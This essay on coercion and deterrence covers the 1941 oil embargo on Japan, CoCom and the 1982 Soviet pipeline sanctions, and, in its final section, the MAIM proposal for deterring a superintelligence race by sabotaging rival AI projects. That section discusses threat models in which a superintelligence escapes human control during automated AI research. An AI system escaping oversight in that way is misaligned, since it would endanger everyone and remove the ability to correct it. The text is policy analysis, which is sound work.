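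Molotov told Hitler that joining the pact was acceptable in principle, but he kept asking about Finland, the Balkans and the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. In his last conversation with Ribbentrop, held during an air-raid alarm, Molotov remarked that the Germans were assuming they had already won the war against England.

On 26 November the Soviet government said it would accept the draft on four conditions:

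- German troops had to leave Finland at once.
- Bulgaria had to sign a mutual assistance pact with the Soviet Union, which would also get a base near the straits.
- The other powers had to recognise the area south of Batum and Baku, towards the Persian Gulf, as the centre of Soviet ambitions.
- Japan had to give up its coal and oil concessions in northern Sakhalin.

Hitler did not bargain, and on 18 December he ordered his forces to prepare to invade the Soviet Union. Tajima argues that an earlier order, in July, had not been final, and that Hitler might still have chosen to win the Soviet Union over politically. If so, the wider coalition was a real possibility for a few months, though Stalin demanded a lot in return.

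Germany did not tell Japan that it now planned to invade the Soviet Union. A German directive of March 1941 forbade any mention of the invasion to the Japanese and called for persuading them to seize Singapore from Britain. Later that month Yosuke Matsuoka, the Japanese foreign minister, visited Berlin to ask for German help in reaching an understanding with Moscow. Ribbentrop told him that Soviet entry into the Tripartite Pact was out of the question. Matsuoka then went to Moscow and signed a neutrality pact with the Soviet Union on 13 April.

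Ten weeks later Germany invaded the Soviet Union without formally notifying Japan. Fumimaro Konoe, the prime minister, called this Germany's second betrayal, after its 1939 non-aggression pact with Stalin. The Soviet Union, which was supposed to strengthen the threat to the United States, was now fighting Germany, and the war in the east tied down German forces. Tajima judges that the Tripartite Pact had become virtually worthless as a deterrent. The invasion also gave Japan an excuse to leave an alliance that was spoiling its relations with the United States, but Konoe's government stayed in it.

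### How Washington read the pact

Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, said on the day Germany, Italy and Japan signed the Tripartite Pact that it did not substantially change a situation that had existed for several years. If he meant this, his government was already treating the three countries as one another's partners, so the pact could add little to American fears.

The pact changed what the American public would support. A State Department paper from 1941, *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*, explains that Americans had been slow to accept anything resembling sanctions. After the pact, opinion hardened enough to support measures such as freezing Japanese assets. Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, had believed war was avoidable until Japan joined the Axis. In a letter quoted in *The Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere*, he wrote that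 he had seen eight years of constructive work swept away. The Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek was delighted because he expected the pact to strengthen American resistance to Japan, and he called it a turning point towards China's final victory.

Fearing a war on two oceans, American commanders advised the government that it was not ready for one and should avoid trouble in the Far East. But Bacon dates this advice to the outbreak of the European war in 1939, a year before the pact, so the pact explains little of the American caution. It mainly helped to turn two separate quarrels into one. The United States also had its own interests in the region, and *To Have and Have Not* (Marshall, 1995) gives American dependence on raw materials from Southeast Asia as a reason for its hard line.

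### Why the oil kept flowing

In 1941 the United States produced more than 60 per cent of the world's petroleum and supplied about 80 per cent of Japan's oil imports, according to Defense Media Network's *The “Noose Around Japan’s Neck”*. Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) puts the American share in the 1930s at 50 per cent, with another 25 per cent from the Dutch East Indies. On either estimate, the two suppliers could cut off at least three-quarters of Japan's oil imports.

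For years, the United States and other oil-producing countries did not try to embargo Japan. Bacon reports that the other countries refused to join an embargo unless the United States guaranteed them military help if it led to trouble with Japan. Their reluctance made sense, since Japan would attack the nearest of them first. The Americans also worried that an embargo would push Japan to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, which were almost defenceless after Germany occupied the Netherlands. The United States stopped selling Japan aviation gasoline and required licences for other petroleum products, but large shipments continued.

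*Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)* (Welles, 1941) records Roosevelt's explanation of this policy to the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, on 24 July 1941. The president said he had allowed the oil exports because cutting them off would have given Japan an incentive or a pretext to move against the Dutch colony. If Japan did so, the Dutch would resist, the British would help them, and the United States, which was helping Britain, would face an "exceedingly serious situation". While the exports continued, Japan had less need to attack and risked losing American oil if it did.

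By then Japan was moving troops into southern Indochina, from which it could threaten Malaya and the Dutch islands. Roosevelt offered to try to get China, Britain and the Netherlands to treat Indochina as neutral territory, like Switzerland, if Japan withdrew. Nomura answered that the need to save face would make this very difficult. On 26 July the United States and Britain froze Japanese assets, and the Dutch East Indies did the same the next day.

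### How a freeze became an embargo

Roosevelt had decided to freeze Japan's money and restrict some exports, but had not decided on a full oil embargo. According to Giddy Minds (2022), he and his cabinet expected to keep selling Japan some oil, after a delay and case by case. But Japan could buy it only with dollars, which it needed permission to spend. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state who led the committee in charge of foreign funds, refused to grant that permission. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* quotes his view that the refusal could not provoke war, because "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster.

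The Korean study *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (안, 2024) summarises the two standard explanations of how the freeze became an oil embargo. The historian Irvine Anderson blamed a bureaucratic tangle in which nobody carried out the leaders' decision to keep selling oil, while Jonathan Utley blamed Acheson for acting on his own. Sources also disagree about what the order of 1 August banned. Tajima calls it a total ban on oil exports, but *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, whose chronology covers 1941 in detail, lists an embargo on aviation gasoline only. This disagreement is easier to understand if the embargo came about largely because officials did not issue payment licences.

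Lehmann (2009) disagrees with both explanations. He argues that the embargo was purposeful, and that the United States had been cultivating Japan's dependence on American oil since soon after the First World War. Even if Lehmann is wrong about July, Roosevelt became responsible for the embargo in August, when he returned from meeting Churchill and let it stand, apparently because he did not want to look like an appeaser.

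The total embargo left the United States with fewer threats to make. While Japan still received some oil, the United States could threaten to withhold the next shipment. Once the shipments had stopped, the only heavier penalty left was war. The United States now needed compellence, because it wanted Japan to give up territory it had already taken.

### Why Tokyo decided not to wait

By September 1941 Japan had about 50 million barrels of oil left, and its navy was burning 2,900 barrels an hour, according to an officer quoted in *The “Blood and Nukes for Oil” Wars*. At that rate the navy alone would use about 25 million barrels a year and empty the stock in just under two years. Friar Musings' *Unintended Consequences* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 18 to 24 months, or less if military operations expanded. Friar Musings' *From Dialogue to War* describes a warning from the navy that it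 expected to lose the means of supplying Japanese forces in the Pacific around the end of 1942.

Japan needed fuel to fight, so it had to decide on war while much of its oil stock remained. Meanwhile the United States was growing stronger. In September the Navy Department announced contracts for 2,800 ships, and American, British and Dutch forces were reinforcing their bases in the region. Bacon considered the two years gained by selling oil a success for this reason. Officials in both capitals believed delay helped the Americans, but Japan could still choose to fight before its position weakened further.

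Bacon thought the German invasion of the Soviet Union made Japan less likely to respond to an embargo by attacking the Dutch, since Japan would be open to attack from all sides in a Pacific war. But in Tokyo, the supporters of southern expansion thought the invasion had reduced the danger from the north. On 2 July, before the freeze, an imperial conference had approved the move south and accepted that Japan must be ready for war with Britain and the United States.

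After the embargo, Japan's leaders agreed on 6 September to be ready for war by the end of October. Later that month the high command proposed 15 October as the deadline for diplomacy and mid-November as the latest date for starting operations. Hideki Tojo's new government reopened the question in October, but another imperial conference resolved to fight on 5 November. Japan's shrinking oil stock limited how long it could resist the American demands, but also made it hurry to attack.

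The pact with Germany still mattered to these plans. In a proposal of 15 November for ending the war, Japanese planners assumed that Germany and Italy would help to defeat Britain, after which the Americans might lose the will to fight. They even raised the possibility that Germany and the Soviet Union would make peace and the Soviets would then join the Axis. The alliance no longer worried Washington much, but it made a desperate war look slightly more hopeful to Japan's leaders.

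### When peace costs as much as defeat

Japan could also have given way, but the American demands were unclear at first and later became very large. In an interview published as *American reaction*, the historian Akira Iriye says that in August the United States seemed to want Japan to withdraw from southern Indochina, or perhaps all of it, in return for oil, and that China became an issue later. By the autumn the United States was asking Japan to leave China and Indochina and to renounce the pact. In late November Japan proposed a limited bargain that would have restored its oil supply. Hull rejected it because it implied an end to American aid for China, and on 26 November he presented broader terms. Japan's leaders saw these as an order to surrender everything they had fought for since 1931. The carriers bound for Hawaii sailed the same day, so Hull's terms did not cause their departure,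 though Tokyo could still have called them back.

Schroeder (2019) argues in *The Axis Alliance and Japanese-American Relations, 1941*, first published in 1958, that the pact mattered less and less in these talks, and that American insistence on Japan's withdrawal from China made a settlement impossible. On this view, the United States might have halted Japan's advance by asking for less. The objection is that a smaller bargain would have left China to fight on with less help, and would have relied on Japan to advance no further.

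The basic condition for deterrence counted holding back as zero. For Japan it had a cost, which can be called K. Taking the position before the freeze as zero, an attack is worth G if it succeeds and −L if it ends in defeat, while staying at peace is worth −K. Japan is deterred only if

(1 − p) × G − p × L < −K

which gives

p > (G + K) / (G + L)

With G = 20 and L = 60 as before, the threshold is 0.25 when K, Japan's loss from holding back, is zero. If a partial embargo increases K to 20, the threshold rises to 0.5. If a complete embargo increases K to 60, the threshold is 1, and even certain defeat is no worse than holding back. Acheson considered only whether an attack would end in disaster, but he also needed to consider what Japan's leaders expected to happen if they did not attack.

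This is why a united embargo was dangerous. If the Dutch had kept selling oil, Japan would have been under less pressure, but it would also have had less reason to seize their wells. Each supplier that joined raised K. (Chip controls tighten more slowly because chips, unlike oil, aren't used up when they run.) Waiting would also have raised L, since Japan would later have had less fuel and faced a larger American fleet. Britain had a similar reason to attack the young German fleet in 1904, but it could build more ships and make friends with its old rivals. Japan could not outbuild the United States, and it refused to make the concessions that reconciliation required.

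American officials disagreed about this danger. On 25 July, the day after Roosevelt told Nomura why he had kept the oil flowing, Miles (1941), the head of army intelligence, predicted in *Memorandum for the Chief of Staff* that effective sanctions would not cause Japan to declare war on the United States or drive it to any aggression that it was not already planning.

Miles was partly right, because the conference of 2 July had already directed Japan's expansion south. But Japan's leaders had not yet set a date for war with the United States, and they began to do so within six weeks of the freeze. *Data commentary*, from the Japanese archive JACAR, describes a growing belief in the army after the embargo that the country was in danger of running out of resources. The embargo probably influenced when Japan attacked more than where it wanted to expand. Jeffrey Record, whose study the Honolulu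 Star-Advertiser summarised, blames Japan's aggression for the war but also accuses the United States of a "grievous miscalculation". He thinks the economic campaign made sense only as a way to weaken Japan before an inevitable war.

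## The technology embargo on the Soviet Union and the 1982 pipeline dispute

The oil embargo on Japan had to hold for less than five months, but during the Cold War the United States had to keep a larger group of countries together for more than forty years. It did so through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members agreed not to sell military technology to the Soviet bloc. In 1982 the United States went beyond this agreement and tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the firms to deliver, and the United States gave up within five months.

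### How CoCom worked

The United States and its allies created CoCom in 1949, and its controls took effect in January 1950, according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*. By the end, its 17 members were the United States, Japan, Australia and most of NATO. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that it remained a "gentlemen's agreement" without a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Officials met in Paris to draw up common lists of banned goods, but CoCom had no power to punish anyone, and each government issued its own licences and prosecuted its own firms.

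Decisions in CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls, had to be unanimous. In the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), an expert panel thought unanimity essential for adding goods to the control lists, because all members had to agree that a new control was wise. But unanimity also let one member keep an item on the list after the others had lost faith in the ban, and they might then enforce it carelessly.

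A firm that wanted to sell a listed item for civilian use applied to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception, which any member could veto. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions each year. The United States asked for most of them, and allies suspected it of trying to get into the Soviet market first, though the panel found no evidence of this. The Nixon administration let an American firm sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped improve Soviet missile guidance.

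CoCom mostly practised denial, withholding technology whatever the Soviet Union did, so its success depended on how far it held Soviet forces back. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Using documents supplied by a Soviet defector, the Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 in the mid-1980s. Spies obtained much of this technology, and even complete loyalty among the allies would not have stopped them. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's inability to absorb what it acquired did more to preserve the Western lead than the embargo did.

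### A pipeline outside the lists

The pipeline was to carry gas about 4,650 kilometres from the Urengoy field in Siberia to the Soviet Union's western border and supply Western Europe for 25 years. European governments wanted cheap gas, less dependence on Middle Eastern oil, and orders for industries with high unemployment. In 1981 President Reagan warned them that the Soviet Union could use the gas for blackmail and spend the earnings on Western technology. He offered American coal and help with nuclear power instead.

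Western firms had contracts for 41 compressor stations, which push the gas along the pipe. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) values the contracts for 22 of the stations at $940 million and those for the other 19 at $560 million. The equipment was not on CoCom's lists. When France approved the sale of a control system for the pipeline in December 1981, it removed certain computer technologies from the order and announced that it would not consult CoCom, because the sale was not strategic.

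On 13 December 1981 the Polish government declared martial law to crush the Solidarity trade union. Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and on 29 December suspended licences for exports of oil and gas equipment. General Electric lost a $175 million order for components including rotors, the rotating parts of the turbines that drive the compressors. The British, German and Italian turbine makers depended on General Electric's rotors. The only other possible source was the French firm Alsthom-Atlantique, which, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), was the only European licensee of General Electric with the facilities to make them.

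The rotors therefore looked like a chokepoint, as long as Alsthom could not sell its own. The CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* records that Commerce Department specialists advised that the December controls would not block or delay the pipeline unless the government extended them abroad. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended them to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American licences. This was an extraterritorial control, an export rule that binds foreign firms outside the issuing state's territory. The extension also applied to contracts the firms had already signed.

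The CIA assessed what the four main firms stood to lose:

| Firm | Soviet order | Importance to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| AEG-Kanis (West Germany) | Turbines worth $250 million | Almost two years' sales; its parent company was virtually bankrupt |
| Nuovo Pignone (Italy) | 19 compressor stations | Up to a year and a half's sales |
| John Brown (Britain) | 21 turbines | Breaking the contract would cost about $250 million and bankrupt the turbine business, which employed 1,700 people |
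| Alsthom-Atlantique (France) | 40 rotors worth $60 million | Less than 3 per cent of a year's sales |

### The European governments intervene

Most of these firms would probably have obeyed the United States if their governments had not intervened. The CIA thought even Alsthom would have complied, to protect its 20-year relationship with General Electric. But Alsthom's majority shareholder was a state-owned company, and on 22 July the French government ordered all French firms to honour their pipeline contracts.

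Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 let ministers forbid British firms to obey foreign trade rules. In early August the trade secretary used it to order John Brown and three other companies to fulfil their contracts. West Germany said it had no power to order AEG-Kanis either way but would welcome the deliveries. Italy hesitated, then said Italian contracts would stand.

In a formal protest of 12 August, the European Community (1982) argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so American law could not apply to them in Europe. It also noted that Washington had justified the rules on foreign policy grounds, not national security grounds. American law itself discouraged American companies from joining other countries' boycotts.

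An American subsidiary was the first to defy the embargo openly. Dresser Industries of Dallas told its French branch to stop work on 21 compressors for the pipeline. The French government requisitioned the branch's services under a 1959 law, and in late August a ship left Le Havre with three of the compressors. The United States responded by barring Dresser France and the nationalised company Creusot-Loire from receiving any American goods, services or technology.

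Within days, four senior officials, including Secretary of State George Shultz, advised Reagan to soften the penalties. When Nuovo Pignone, John Brown and AEG-Kanis sent their first shipments in September and October, the United States cut them off only from American oil and gas equipment and technology (Hardt and Gold, *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, 1982). The later violators received lighter penalties than the first, which gave the remaining firms little reason to withhold their shipments.

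Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, while Poland was still under martial law. He announced that the allies had agreed to strengthen CoCom, coordinate their lending to the Soviet Union, and sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied other sources of energy. France denied being a party to the agreement.

### Why the threat failed

The loss that the sanctions threatened was probably too small to make Soviet leaders loosen their hold on Poland. The administration said the sanctions would delay the pipeline by up to two years, while the CIA expected full deliveries about a year late. Ed Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told the Senate that the embargo alone was unlikely to cause significant delay. The Soviet Union could use spare capacity in older pipelines, make its own turbines, or move equipment from domestic pipelines to the new one. The CIA estimated that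 a slower start would cost the Soviet Union roughly $1.5 billion a year for a year or two. Deliveries to Western Europe began in 1984, as planned.

The American threat to the Soviet Union could work only if a second threat, to the European firms, worked first. The second threat failed because the firms' own governments legally ordered them to deliver, so they could not give in to American pressure. To make the sanctions work after that, the United States would have had to coerce France and Britain themselves, risking the NATO alliance to delay one pipeline.

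The allies also bore most of the cost. In the House of Lords on 2 August, a minister complained that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union (Hansard, 1982). Reagan had ended President Carter's grain embargo the year before. Another speaker noted that unemployment was close to 20 per cent in Clydebank, where John Brown made its turbines. American companies, including General Electric and the tractor maker Caterpillar, did lose orders, but allied firms could see from those losses what they could gain by not joining in. Japan's Komatsu signed contracts to supply 900 pipelaying machines like the ones Caterpillar could no longer sell.

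Lisa Martin argues in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) that a leading state can win cooperation by visibly accepting costs of its own. American grain sales to the Soviet Union had the opposite effect. Ending them would have made the American position more credible, but might not have been enough to win European cooperation, because the Europeans wanted the pipeline for its own sake. War on the Rocks attributes the failure to the United States misjudging how much they wanted it.

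The allies also had not agreed on what the sanctions were for. According to Riddle, an online journal about Russia, the Europeans saw no clear proof that the Soviet Union had ordered the crackdown in Poland, and they suspected the Americans of using it as a pretext to stop a project Washington had opposed all along. The Soviet government could reach the same conclusion. If Washington wanted to stop the pipeline regardless of Poland, concessions there would not have saved it, so the threat lacked the assurance that compliance would bring relief.

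Yet the United States had once stopped a similar trade. In 1962 it persuaded NATO to recommend a ban on selling the Soviet Union large-diameter pipe for an oil pipeline, and West Germany made its steel companies break their contracts, though Britain refused to comply. Bruce Jentleson compares the two disputes in *Pipeline Politics* (1986) and finds that the United States lost much of its influence over its allies between them. The allies had recovered from the war, and after the oil shocks of the 1970s the United States could not offer them a secure alternative to Soviet energy.

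### Did the quarrel lead to tighter controls?

Some defenders of the sanctions think they led to stricter controls on military technology, which the allies accepted in return for American retreat over the pipeline. CoCom did become stricter. It held high-level meetings in 1982, 1983 and 1985, added machine tools, robotics and equipment for making semiconductors to its list, and created a group of military advisers. It also settled a ten-year argument over computers by lifting controls on the less powerful ones. The National Academies panel judged that the United States could rely on CoCom with much more confidence in 1987 than a few years earlier.

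The dates weaken the claim that the pipeline dispute caused CoCom's revival. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, CoCom's members had already agreed to stop granting exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union. At a summit in July 1981, Reagan persuaded the allies to hold the first high-level meeting, which took place in January 1982, five months before he extended the sanctions. That meeting launched the review that led to most of the later additions to the lists. The panel wrote that the revival succeeded despite the pipeline dispute because the allies agreed that Soviet use of Western technology was a military danger.

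The dispute may still have sped up the tightening of military controls. By October 1982 NATO's foreign ministers were eager to end the dispute, and the Europeans could offer tighter controls at little cost to their industries. But they had already been moving that way, and the United States might have got much the same result by asking. The allies resisted its attempts to add oil and gas equipment to CoCom's list both before and after the dispute.

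### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

In 1987 the United States established that the Soviet Union had obtained Western machines for cutting quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had sold the Soviets four giant milling machines for $17.4 million, and the Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg had supplied the computer controls. Both the machines and the controls were on CoCom's list of restricted exports. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, the purchase took place in April 1981, and Japan's trade ministry was told that the machines were a simpler model that the rules allowed.

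The deal came before the reforms, so it is weak evidence of whether they worked. It does show how one member's lapse can lead to another's. Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba at first refused to sell, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar machines. The French argued that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits and that CoCom "did not work very well" anyway. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, Norwegian police later found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years.

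Congress again wanted to punish allied companies, and both houses voted for trade sanctions, but this time the administration objected. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official in charge of technology security, told Multinational Monitor (1987) that he opposed a ban on imports from the two firms. In 1988 Congress passed narrower penalties, including a three-year ban on imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company.

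In 1987 Japan and Norway reacted very differently from how the Europeans had in 1982. Both admitted that their penalties had been too weak and strengthened their laws, according to an administration paper in the files of the CIA (1987). The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported that Japan had significantly tightened its enforcement by March 1988. American anger and the danger of losing American customers must have contributed. But in 1982 similar pressure had led governments to order their firms to defy the United States. In the 1987 case the firms had broken a rule that their own governments had accepted, so those governments had no reason to protect the trade.

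### Controls that reach into allied countries

American controls over foreign firms outlasted the pipeline dispute. A 1959 rule already applied American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology, and foreign companies still needed American permission to re-export certain American products. The MATCH Act, a recent American bill on chipmaking equipment, relies on the same kind of control over foreign firms.

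The National Academies panel found that foreign businesses often ignored the re-export rules, especially when the American parts were a small share of the product. In every country the panel visited, officials and executives objected to the rules strongly, out of proportion to what their companies then lost by them. They took the rules as a sign that the US government did not trust them. In February 1986 the European Parliament urged member states to pass blocking laws like Britain's.

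The panel could see why the United States wanted a second check, since some allies policed their exports poorly. But it doubted that American officials could stop exports from a distance when the local government had failed to stop them. It also warned that companies might respond by moving the development and sale of some technology to countries with weaker controls.

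## The proposal to deter a superintelligence race by sabotage

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Part of its appeal is that a state that can disable a rival's data centres by itself doesn't need foreign firms to obey it, whereas the pipeline sanctions failed because France and Britain ordered their firms to deliver.

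### Why attack a research project?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a state would have two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. The rival might keep control of it and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Promises of good behaviour would remove neither fear. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

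The proposal's main concern is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development on their own and each generation designs the next. A country that started one a few months before its rivals might speed up its research so much that they could never catch up. The risk of losing control would also be high, because people would supervise very little of the work.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that such a gap would open. Between 2022 and 2025 the United States kept its lead in AI, but China stayed only about six months behind. China could probably also steal the files that contain a trained model. And nuclear powers might protect enough of their weapons to retaliate against any attacker, however good its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that once a recursion begins, a small lead in time could become a very large lead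 in capability. The record from 2022 to 2025 can't settle this, because the disagreement is about what happens after a recursion begins. A government could still act on its fear of such a gap, even if that fear is mistaken.

### From spying to strikes

The proposal arranges the possible responses on an escalation ladder:

1. espionage, to find out how close the rival is;
2. covert sabotage that spoils training runs;
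3. open cyberattacks on AI infrastructure;
4. physical strikes on data centres;
5. wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

Starting near the bottom gives the target a chance to stop before the damage becomes severe. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that an attacker unsure what will work may also have to try the milder measures to learn whether it needs the harsher ones. Each step also shows the attacker's determination, so a rival who dismissed the first warning as a bluff may believe the next.

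Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest several ways to make deterrence by sabotage less likely to end in war. States would explain in advance which kinds of AI project they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would learn to tell dangerous projects from data centres that merely run consumer services, and leave the latter alone. Over time they would let one another verify where AI chips are and inspect data centres, perhaps using AI for some of the inspecting.

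The proposal also asks states to leave their own projects somewhat exposed. If one country fortifies its data centres, its rivals may conclude that it is about to make a bid for dominance and attack while they still can. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney therefore argues that a government that wants MAIM to work should not give its AI developers the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals who can't monitor or disrupt the work by computer may turn to missiles.

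### Is it already happening?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers. In a TIME article for general readers, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they were more cautious and expected it to "become the default regime" as nations recognized the possibility. They recommended MAIM in both.

Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred the prediction with the recommendation. A commenter on their essay admitted that this could have been clearer and tried to separate the two. As a description, MAIM relies on advanced AI's need for large, concentrated data centres, which other states can watch and cripple. The recommendation is that states should preserve this vulnerability even if the technology changes, for example if developers learn to train systems with fewer chips or at scattered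 sites.

In April 2025, Abecassis questioned the descriptive claim by asking why, if states have such strong reasons to threaten each other's AI projects, nobody had seen threats or sabotage apart from export controls. Some of this activity might be secret. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing attacks on their technology. But a threat can only deter people who know about it, so secret preparations are weak evidence that deterrence exists.

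To assess the recommendation, Delaney compares three outcomes: MAIM leads to nuclear war, MAIM leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. A slowdown gives researchers more time to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its developers intend, but the United States then has to share control of the future with China.

Some invented numbers show how much turns on these judgements. Suppose a future dominated by the United States is worth 100, a shared one 80, a failure of alignment nothing, and nuclear war −200. The chance of solving alignment is 0.6 with a slowdown and 0.4 without. Racing is then worth 0.4 × 100 = 40, and a slowdown 0.6 × 80 = 48. If w is the chance that MAIM causes a nuclear war instead of a slowdown, MAIM is the better choice when

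(1 − w) × 48 − w × 200 > 40

which requires w to be below about 3 per cent. But if the chance of solving alignment without a slowdown is only 0.1, MAIM is worth choosing at any w up to about 15 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja would object that this treats racing as free of any risk of war. They think an uncontrolled race would be more likely to cause one.

Other researchers want stability without threats of sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to make the AI ecosystem more resilient without disrupting American progress, a goal that is hard to reconcile with advice to keep data centres vulnerable. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International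 Security* (2025), argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

### Stopping the act, not avenging it

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy it afterwards. The expectation of retaliation deters the attacker, even though retaliating wouldn't save the victim.

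MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial. It is meant to stop a rival from building a superintelligence, because retaliating after one appears might be impossible. The top of the escalation ladder, however, where the attacker threatens assets unrelated to AI, is deterrence by punishment.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, examined the nuclear comparison soon after the paper came out. Building partly on their work, Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make MAD reliable:

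- The act that triggers retaliation is unmistakable.
- The victim can see the attack coming.
- The victim knows who attacked.
- The victim's weapons survive the first strike.
- Retaliation is almost certain to succeed.
- Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves.
- Both sides understand all this.

They conclude that MAIM lacks clear triggers, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding, and may lack the other three.

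Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the comparison with MAD was only a teaching device. They argue that MAIM doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, because it isn't a response to one. They say it doesn't need attribution either, since a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, and point out that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions have often looked doubtful.

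This answers two of the seven objections, but the other five don't depend on retaliation. A saboteur still has to know what to respond to, detect it in time and succeed. The shift from retaliation to prevention also creates a problem that MAD mostly avoids. A country whose nuclear weapons will survive an attack can wait to see whether one is coming, while a country that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes. If it waits for better evidence, it may act too late.

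The critics also question whether the threat is legitimate. Rehman and colleagues call it unilateral and coercive. Firing missiles at a data centre is not a normal response to training an AI system, which is a normal commercial activity. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They expect opinion to change as governments come to understand superintelligence, and point out that MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may change, but for the argument to work, it must change before the crisis, and among the attacker's allies as well as in the attacking country.

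### What a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot fully judge a rival's progress by counting chips and photographing data centres, because progress also depends on new algorithms, new model designs and ways to learn more from less data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less than comparable American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

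Arnold distinguishes two kinds of error. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and order sabotage when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new model design and learn of it only after China had become dominant. A government that fears the second error more will tolerate more of the first, so it may attack a rival that is keeping to the rules. That weakens the assurance on which any threat depends, that rivals who comply won't be attacked.

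He adds three complications. A breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it. Research takes place in many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States when he wrote, and some laboratories spread their work over several sites. Spying can also cause a crisis, because the target can't tell whether a spy is checking on its progress or stealing its methods. He describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to strike first, so it wants to strike sooner.

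Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say any race to superintelligence would have this problem. Without MAIM, governments would be just as ignorant and afraid, and would have no agreed way to communicate. They also say that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. When they wrote, security at AI companies was so lax that a capable intelligence service could learn a great deal.

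They are right that the ignorance would exist anyway. But a declared threat of sabotage gives the target another reason to hide its work, and Arnold expects states to spread false information for this purpose. MAIM would therefore have to improve transparency by more than the threat reduces it. Inspections might do that if both sides accept them, but a threat backed only by spies probably would not.

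### Where to draw the line

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence to succeed, drawn from the wider literature. Three concern the red line. The unwanted action must be impossible without crossing it, the other side must be able to monitor it, and both sides must know where it is. The others are that the threatener is able and willing to act, that the penalty outweighs the gain, and that the target responds to incentives. He considers the red lines the weakest part of the proposal.

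Hendrycks has suggested a specific line, the use of thousands of AIs to do fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this comes too late, since it is nearly the last step before superintelligence and leaves hardly any margin for error. It is also hard to locate. AI systems take over research gradually, and no single week's improvement looks like a reason to attack another country. Drawing the line earlier, at systems that *could* do the research, raises other difficulties:

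- A model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, so there may be no separate dangerous project to forbid.
- Developers themselves can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.
- A model can become much more capable after its main training, when developers refine it and connect it to other software.

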